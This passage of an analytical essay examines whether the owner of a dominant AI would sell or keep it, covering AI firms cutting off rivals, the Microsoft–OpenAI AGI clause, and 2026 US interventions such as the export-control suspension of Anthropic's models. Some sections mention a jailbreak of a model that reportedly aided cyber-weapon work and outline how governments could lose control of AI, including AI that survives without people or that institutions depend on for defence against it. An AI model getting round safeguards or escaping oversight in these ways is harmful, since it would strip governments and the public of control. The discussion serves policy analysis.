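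Anthropic added tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, and shares of the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors overreacted, because most law firms and banks will still want an outside supplier to check software they depend on. Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio may also lead it into drug discovery.

AI companies may be entering their customers' markets because their models have become too similar to earn much by themselves. Mihir Kshirsagar, an attorney at Princeton University, argues that if customers can get a comparable model elsewhere, developers need income from applications to pay for their data centres. In that case the companies are expanding because they lack a lead, which is nearly the opposite of premise 1. They can also do so without withholding their models. Anthropic sold models to Cursor while competing with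 it, and still won about a quarter of the market.

The companies refuse to sell to some competitors. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google has a similar rule. Anthropic bans customers from building competing products, a broader rule that would in principle let it refuse any company whose application competed with one of Anthropic's.

Anthropic has cut off three competitors, each for a somewhat different reason:

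- When it cut off Windsurf in 2025, as OpenAI was about to buy the start-up, its chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also trying to sell Claude Code to the customers Windsurf wanted.
- In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI itself, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test its GPT-5 model before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models in coding, writing and safety.
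- In January 2026 it blocked Elon Musk's company xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to help train and test its own model.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, after SpaceX, a competitor in AI, had bought Cursor.

All four decisions fit premise 3 better than premise 2. The companies were trying to stop competing AI developers from benefiting from their models, but kept selling to almost everyone else. Safety is an unlikely motive, since Anthropic didn't accuse Windsurf of doing anything dangerous. The companies may have wanted to save chips, but that would be a strange reason to single out competitors.

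The xAI case also shows how hard it is to sell selectively. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was a customer of Anthropic, so Anthropic had to monitor what people did with a product built on its model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that the company is "not perfectly good" at stopping competitors from using its models internally. An owner that wanted to exclude only its rivals would have the same difficulty, and might exclude more customers than it wished.

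### Microsoft and the AGI clause

OpenAI once had a contract that let it license its early models and keep a dominant AI for itself. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power and would raise some of it by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

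The clause changed several times, as Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes:

| Date | Who or what decided that AGI had arrived | Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No measurable test | Preferred partner for technology before AGI |
| 2023 agreement | Systems able to earn the maximum profit due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | End at AGI |
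| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to verification by independent experts | Exclusive until AGI; rights to confidential research methods end at AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first |
| April 2026 | No longer relevant | A non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 |

A clause of this kind gives OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that it has arrived. The profit test in the 2023 agreement reduced this problem, because OpenAI couldn't withhold a system from Microsoft merely because it did well on benchmarks. But the test depended on how much the system could earn, which is hard to prove before it has earned the money. An owner that used its AI secretly could have passed the test without its licensee knowing.

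The clause could have served either of two purposes, and nobody will find out which would have prevailed. It could have protected OpenAI's declared mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, which a single company with exclusive rights to AGI would obstruct. It would also have let OpenAI take back its most valuable product just when it became worth keeping.

In April 2026 OpenAI gave up the right to end Microsoft's licence once AGI was reached. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, and OpenAI agreed to keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, however far the technology advances. This supports the earlier point that an owner is easier to bind before anyone knows who will build the dominant AI. OpenAI needed money and partners, and it accepted a licence that may still be in force if it builds a dominant AI before 2033.

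Microsoft's licence from OpenAI has some features of licensed production, because Microsoft has its own data centres, but no public authority supervises it. Depending on the wording of the contract, the licence might not cover a system that OpenAI never turns into a product. OpenAI might also decide not to honour the contract if it became powerful enough.

### Bills that only customers can pay

The strongest reason for today's companies to sell is that they have promised to spend more than they earn. Brookings reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was on track to spend $1.4 trillion over the next eight to ten years, or $140 billion to $175 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was then around $20 billion a year. By late September it had risen to an annual rate of nearly $70 billion, according to an Axios report based on unnamed sources.

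Trading on financial markets wouldn't pay for OpenAI's plans. If OpenAI kept its AI and used it to replace the most successful trading firm, it would take in only about $50 billion a year. To cover its planned spending, it would need to take most of the trading industry's $200 billion or enter several other large industries at the same time.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that business customers alone spent $37 billion on AI models in 2025. Anthropic had 40% of this market, or about $15 billion, and OpenAI had 27%. Anthropic has since listed its shares on the Nasdaq. Its new shareholders would probably object if it gave up most of its sales for internal businesses that didn't yet exist.

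How the companies divide their chips between customers and their own work is less clear. The estimate that Thayer cites in support of his quota would leave more than 60% of developers' computing power for training and research. Most of the research goes into models that the companies later sell, so not all of this computing power is used for models they keep to themselves. But a developer could increase its research without buying any chips by reassigning some that serve customers.

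### How long a lead lasts

Premise 1 requires a lead that competitors can't quickly close. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026, Minnesota Law Review) argues that the present market makes such a lead unlikely. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. Other legal scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, believe AI may be one, because training a frontier model is so expensive that few can attempt it, and because a company with more users collects more data, which improves its model and attracts still more users.

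Goldstein and Salib reply that only the first company to reach a given level of ability bears the high cost. Each improvement takes much more computing power than the one before. If each step in ability costs ten times as much as the last, a company that spends $1 billion on training is only one step ahead of a company that spends $100 million. Better algorithms also keep lowering the cost of reaching the leader's current level. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open models match the frontier after about six months, at a fraction of the cost, and expect this to continue indefinitely.

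They also think user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve their models mainly by having them practise in virtual environments, on problems whose answers a computer can check. A company with few users can also build good environments, so a small lead in customers shouldn't grow into a permanent one.

However, this second argument strengthens an owner's case for keeping its AI. In objecting to UberTool, Hanson argued that a company slows its own progress when it cuts itself off from outside users. If an AI learns mostly from environments that its developer builds, the developer loses less by turning customers away. The dispute over Navier–Stokes suggests that customers' data may still be worth something, but it doesn't show how much.

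The six-month lag is also measured from models that are already public. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, and open models match it six months after that, the company's lead is a year. If it never sold the model, the lead might be longer, because competitors couldn't train on its outputs. Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are one company's account, but together with xAI's use of Claude they suggest that some followers depend partly on the leaders' products.

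The gap between the leading companies looks short, even for unreleased models. Alpöge and Buckmaster published their stronger Navier–Stokes result ten weeks after OpenAI published its own. The comparison is rough because the two mathematicians had a long head start on the problem and used OpenAI's products as well as Claude.

A short lead can still be very profitable. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had almost 90% of the business market, although cheap Chinese models with similar coding abilities became available soon afterwards. Brookings notes that large companies made little use of these models in their own development work, while start-ups welcomed them. Many customers evidently pay a lot for a model that is a few months better, or for a supplier they trust. As long as they do, an owner with a six-month lead has a good reason to sell while the lead lasts.

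Goldstein and Salib's evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI took over the research, the same six months could mean a much larger gap in ability, as Cotra argues.

### Distinguishing safety from profit

Each motive for withholding a model should leave different traces:

| Motive | Use inside the company | Who else gets access | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
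| Profit | Heavy, in the company's own businesses | Customers who don't compete with those businesses | When rivals catch up |
| Safety | Restricted too, if the model is hard to control | Anyone who can use it securely, including competitors | When safeguards work |
| Scarce chips | Only the most valuable tasks | Customers who pay the most | When more chips arrive |
| Government request | Whatever the government allows | Users the government accepts | When the government agrees |

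To judge why a company withholds a model, it is most useful to know whether the company makes money by using the model itself. If Anthropic refused to sell a model on safety grounds while its own drug business made billions with it, outsiders would have reason to doubt the explanation. They couldn't be sure, though, because a company might honestly trust its own staff more than strangers. A better test would be whether Anthropic refused a drug company that offered to use the model under the same security as Anthropic's staff. Fear of competition would explain that refusal better than fear of misuse.

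None of the restrictions in 2026 clearly fails this test. The known internal uses of unreleased models are mathematics, which has cost more than it earned, and work on AI itself. The work on AI is harder to judge because a model that helps build its successor brings in no revenue. It wouldn't appear as income in the accounts that Anthropic now has to publish as a listed company, but it could still be the company's most valuable use of its chips. To detect whether a company is keeping a model for this purpose, an auditor would have to see how much computing power each withheld model uses and what the model is used for.

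## What governments have managed to impose on AI companies

An auditor can find out how a company uses a withheld model only if the company cooperates or the law obliges it to. Anyone who wants to make the owner of a dominant AI share it faces the same obstacle, and premise 5 is that nobody can do it. In 2026 governments intervened in AI companies' decisions far more than before, but an intervention can rest on any of four powers:

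- stopping a release, by forbidding a company to offer a model to some or all customers
- seeing inside a company, by requiring reports, tests, audits or documents
- stopping internal use, by forbidding a company to run a model for its own purposes
- compelling supply, by making a company sell access to a model or license it to other firms

Only the last of these would show that premise 5 is false, and it is also the hardest to use. If a government stops a release, officials can easily tell whether the company has obeyed, because customers notice within minutes that the model has gone. Nobody outside would notice if the company kept running a forbidden model on its own servers, so a government can't stop internal use unless it can also see what the company is running. To compel supply, officials also have to settle exactly what the company must provide and at what price. A licensee would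 probably also need the company's engineers to get the model working.

### A release stopped within hours

At the start of June 2026, the US government had no settled procedure for vetting new models. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May, but he postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, though some industry officials had pushed for 14 (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

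Developers don't have to take part in the frontier model framework that President Trump established by executive order. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design it, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The framework includes classified tests that the National Security Agency administers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

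The government acted much more forcefully ten days later, on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, but it kept selling its older models.

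*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as Sacks gave it. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

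Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

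Outsiders can't tell from these accounts how dangerous the jailbreak was. For premise 5, it matters more that Anthropic reportedly turned down a request and then obeyed an order within hours, although it thought the order was mistaken.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these promises or if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions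 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### An untested legal basis

The order relied on export control law, which the US government had already used to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

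Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with it. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to every foreigner. It also didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The more basic problem is that customers receive only the model's answers, never the model itself. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

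The government could reply that customers can distil a model from its answers, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. That argument would probably fail, according to the Harvard Law Review, because of how the rules treat software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs isn't a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer.

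No court settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June the legal technology company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that the company dropped the suit once the models returned. The government therefore kept two models off the market for almost three weeks without having to defend its authority in court.

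This law would be much stronger against licensed production abroad. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case of a controlled technology, because they are the technology itself. The US government could probably forbid a licence that let a foreign firm run a dominant AI, but it might lose in court if it tried to stop the same firm from using the AI through an API.

### Customers approved one at a time

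In late June the White House asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. A source cited in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that OpenAI and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

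OpenAI agreed but objected in public. It said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer networks. According to TechCentral, Altman said extensive safety testing was a reasonable idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

OpenAI complied without any legal obligation, two weeks after it had seen how an order affected Anthropic. It also hoped that cooperation would lead to a wider release within weeks. A government can evidently achieve quite a lot through requests when companies believe it might act if they refuse. But Gold reports that the companies weren't sure who was in charge, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department.

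In June the government approved OpenAI's customers one at a time, which slightly resembles the supervision in licensed production, where a public authority has a say in who gets the AI. But the government used its say only to keep customers out, and nothing in the arrangement let it make OpenAI serve a customer the company wanted to refuse.

### Seeing inside a company

Anthropic returned to the market by agreeing to give the government more information. Bove reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to set up research teams to address the government's concerns. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. These promises cover models that Anthropic means to release, so officials might learn little about one that it planned to keep to itself.

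Some laws cover companies' internal use of their AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, takes effect in January 2027. A California official who reads one of the risk summaries may learn that a powerful unreleased model exists, but still depends on the company's description of it.

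The European Union has broader powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act's preamble exempts a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An owner that used its AI to design drugs for sale might not qualify, but one that used it only for further AI research might.

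The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could sign while it needed the government's goodwill and withdraw once it no longer did. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, can legally compel companies to produce documents. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but an investigation doesn't by itself change who may use a model.

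### Stopping internal use

The June order also came closer than any other measure to stopping a company from using its own model. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even at work, but employees who were American citizens or permanent residents could continue. The models remained on Anthropic's servers, and the government never asked the company to delete them or stop using them in research.

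Rozenshtein points out that this restriction could have backfired, because some of the foreign employees might have been the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The June order would also have been a poor way to restrain an owner, because it restricted who could use the AI but not what they could use it for. A company run entirely by Americans could obey such an order while using its AI to take over one industry after another.

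OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn. This pause restricted internal use much more, but the company imposed it on itself.

### Compelling a company to supply

The US government has tried once to make an AI company supply a model on terms it had rejected. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

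The government then punished Anthropic by buying less from it. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in work for the department.

Anthropic challenged both decisions in court, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one of them because the law behind it required sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which didn't describe a company enforcing its contract. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. The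 law behind that decision covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority ruled that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, which remains in force.

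The government therefore won the right to stop using Claude, but didn't get the unrestricted model it had asked for. A boycott is a serious penalty for a company that wants customers, but an owner that keeps its AI to itself has already chosen to have none. If the AI were dominant, a boycott would also hurt the government more than the owner, since no other supplier could provide anything as good. Even with several alternatives available, the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude.

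A government can compel a technology company to share with its competitors if the law supports it and it has enough time. The US Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020 for illegally monopolising internet search. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on the remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the suit was filed. Google kept its search engine, and the judge refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index data and some data about how people use the search engine. Google then appealed.

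The Google case depended on evidence that the company had broken competition law in a market it already served. An owner that had never sold its AI might not have broken that law, so the government would first have to find a legal basis for making it share.

| Power | Case | What the government got |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | Export-control order to Anthropic | Two models off the market for up to 19 days |
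| Stopping a release | Request to OpenAI | Approval of GPT-5.6's first customers |
| Seeing inside | June executive order and September accord | Voluntary tests and audits |
| Seeing inside | Terms for restoring Fable 5 | Anthropic's promise of tests before release and reports of malicious use |
| Seeing inside | California and New York laws | Compulsory reports, in New York from 2027 |
| Seeing inside | EU AI Act | Documents and tests on demand; also a power to withdraw models |
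| Seeing inside | FTC investigation | Power to demand documents |
| Stopping internal use | Export-control order's effect on staff | A ban for foreign employees only |
| Compelling supply | Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" | A refusal, followed by its own boycott |
| Compelling supply | Google search case | Some data for competitors after almost five years, subject to appeal |

### After the November elections

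In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AI was an important issue in the campaign. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

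The election will mostly strengthen Congress's power to get information from AI companies. From January 2027, Democratic committee leaders will be able to summon executives and subpoena documents. They have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The companies can decline until the committee leaders have subpoena power.

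New laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which leaves the Democrats about 30 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that Trump also keeps the tools he had before the election, including the voluntary framework and the government's rules for buying AI. The Commerce Department can still send a letter like the one of 12 June.

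The leading proposals in Congress would impose safety standards, independent audits, incident reporting, or liability for harm, or would let the government halt dangerous models. These measures would strengthen the government's power to inspect companies or stop them, but an owner could comply with all of them and still refuse to let other firms use its AI.

### How a government could lose its powers

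A government that can stop a release today may not be able to stop a dominant AI later. Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how reversible each is. He assumes governments would restrain it by banning training above a certain amount of computing power and moving the larger collections of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.

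| Barnett's rating | Ways of losing the ability to restrain AI |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; tampering with the monitoring of chips; states that refuse international inspection; threats of punishment that nobody believes |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread over many small sites; failure to restrict research; society's dependence on AI; shifts in world politics |
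| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI that can survive without people |

Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model as one that could cause large-scale harm, help to build another that could, or do either after modification. A dominant AI would almost certainly qualify. He thinks that training such a model damages a government's options almost irreversibly, even if the owner never releases it. Developers make many copies of the weights during training, and nobody can yet prove to a rival state that no copies remain. By this reasoning, the June order came too late, because it stopped customers from using a model that Anthropic had already built.

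More efficient algorithms also weaken a government's control. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then in two years an equally good one would take about 11,000 at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast rate. Inspectors can easily find 11,000 chips in one place, but 28 would be much harder to find because they would fit in an ordinary office.

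Even if anyone could match today's best model with an office full of chips, a government could still find the owner of a dominant AI, though its imitators would be harder to find. To stay ahead, the owner has to keep training better models and run a great many copies at once, and both take large data centres.

Barnett counts political influence among the reversible problems, and recent events give this some support. AI companies and their investors have tried to gain such influence. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The calls that reportedly made Trump postpone his executive order were more effective than most advertising could be, since the next version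 gave the government a third as much time with each model.

The chipmaker Nvidia had similar success for a while. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let it sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Nvidia's influence had lasted for months, but it faded within weeks after a scandal drew attention to the company's dealings. In November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies and moved to close a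 loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

However, Barnett also expects political influence and dependence on AI to reinforce each other. As more businesses, hospitals and government offices rely on a company's AI, its executives gain influence, which they can use to encourage more reliance. Since he considers dependence hard to reverse, influence based on it should be hard to reverse too. Nvidia's influence came from lobbying, so it isn't a good guide to influence that comes from dependence.

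Regulators may also know too little to use their powers. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. But officials seem to have learned of the disputed jailbreak only after the launch, from another company. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, fewer outsiders would have been looking for problems. The federal body that tests frontier models has changed its name twice, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask whether changes in its leadership and staff have reduced its capacity and independence.

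A government would be in the most danger if it needed the owner's AI for its own defence. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about this. The appeals court accepted that a supplier could limit what its AI does for the military through how it trains the model, and Hegseth responded by removing Claude. He could do this because other companies sold similar models. If only one company's AI could protect the military's networks from attack, removing it would leave them exposed, and the owner would know that. Cotra describes this scenario as one in which institutions need Claude to protect themselves from Claude.

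### What a state still has

For now, AI companies need many things that a government can take away. They rely on the courts to enforce their contracts and protect their property. Anthropic obeyed the export-control order despite disagreeing with it, and went to court to challenge the Pentagon's decisions. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of another shutdown, could have hindered the sale.

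Chips are the strongest physical means of control. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett recommends keeping computing power concentrated, for example by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent chips through the cloud. As a last resort, officials could have the chips disconnected and send inspectors to check that they stayed off.

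Voters and local officials can also slow a company's growth. In November they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These measures limit what companies can build next, so they would do little to constrain an owner that already had enough chips for a dominant AI.

Informal pressure can work even without legal force. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it didn't intend to bring back Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during the scandal. By 23 November, it had reinstated him after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, who had no legal duty to listen. A president might put similar pressure on an AI company's board to license its technology, although directors have less to lose by restoring a successful executive than by giving up a monopoly.

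Several of these means would weaken if an owner kept its AI and earned its money in other ways:

| What the company needs | How a government can use it | If the owner keeps a dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Stop the release, or boycott the company | Little effect on the AI, though the government can still block the drugs or software it produces |
| Investors | Threaten another shutdown | Little effect once the owner can pay its own bills |
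| Staff | Bar foreigners, or question employees | Weaker if the AI does most of the research |
| Courts | Refuse to protect its property | Still strong while it owns property and makes contracts |
| Chips and electricity | Block deliveries or cut the power | Still strong, unless the state depends on the same machines |

A government would also hesitate to use its strongest measures for a modest purpose. Cutting off a data centre's electricity might be justified to stop an owner from overthrowing the government, but it seems disproportionate in a dispute over whether a drug company may license an AI at a fair price.

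Foreign governments have even fewer options. In June, European customers lost access to Anthropic's models when the company switched them off because of a decision in Washington. Some European lawmakers described this as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to have its own AI (Sobhan). The EU can remove an American model from its market, but it can't make an American company offer one there, least of all against Washington's wishes.

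### Why stopping is easier than sharing

In June the US government stopped a release with one letter. The record contains no case of a government making an AI company give competitors its model, or even general access to it. This is partly because sharing takes more effort than stopping. To obey the June order, Anthropic only had to switch something off, and users everywhere could see that it had. A company ordered to share can delay, dispute the price, or provide a worse version, and the government may need years to prove it.

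The comparison with the Google case exaggerates the difference, though, because officials brought an ordinary lawsuit against Google but used an emergency national-security power in the other case. They might also be able to compel supply quickly under a national-security law. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to accept government contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other orders. The military might be able to obtain a dominant AI this way within weeks, but the Act wasn't designed to give the AI to the owner's competitors. Congress would probably have to pass a new law for that. It has passed laws of this kind before. In 1954, for example, it let the Atomic Energy Commission require patent owners to grant licences.

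A government could also use its control over sales to obtain other powers. Anthropic accepted closer supervision in June so that it could sell its models again, and a future government might bar an owner from selling anything until it licenses its AI. The less the owner wants to sell, the weaker that threat is. An owner that makes its money by using the AI itself could stay out of the market, so the government would also need the power to stop internal use, which it has hardly tried to do.

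The power to stop releases also makes licensing a little less attractive relative to keeping. In the licensing example where each firm could make only 20 units, the owner earned up to 1,900 by licensing its AI and 1,200 by keeping it. If it expects the government to suspend its licence half of the time, but can still use the AI itself during suspensions, licensing earns about 1,550 on average, which is still better than keeping. But if the suspensions also cost it more than 350 in refunds and lost trust, it would do better never to license.

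A government that forces an owner to share its weights with licensees gives up some of its ability to stop the AI later, because it would have to recall every licensee's copy. If it instead makes the owner sell access, the weights stay in one place and a single order can still switch the AI off, but everyone who uses it continues to depend on the owner.
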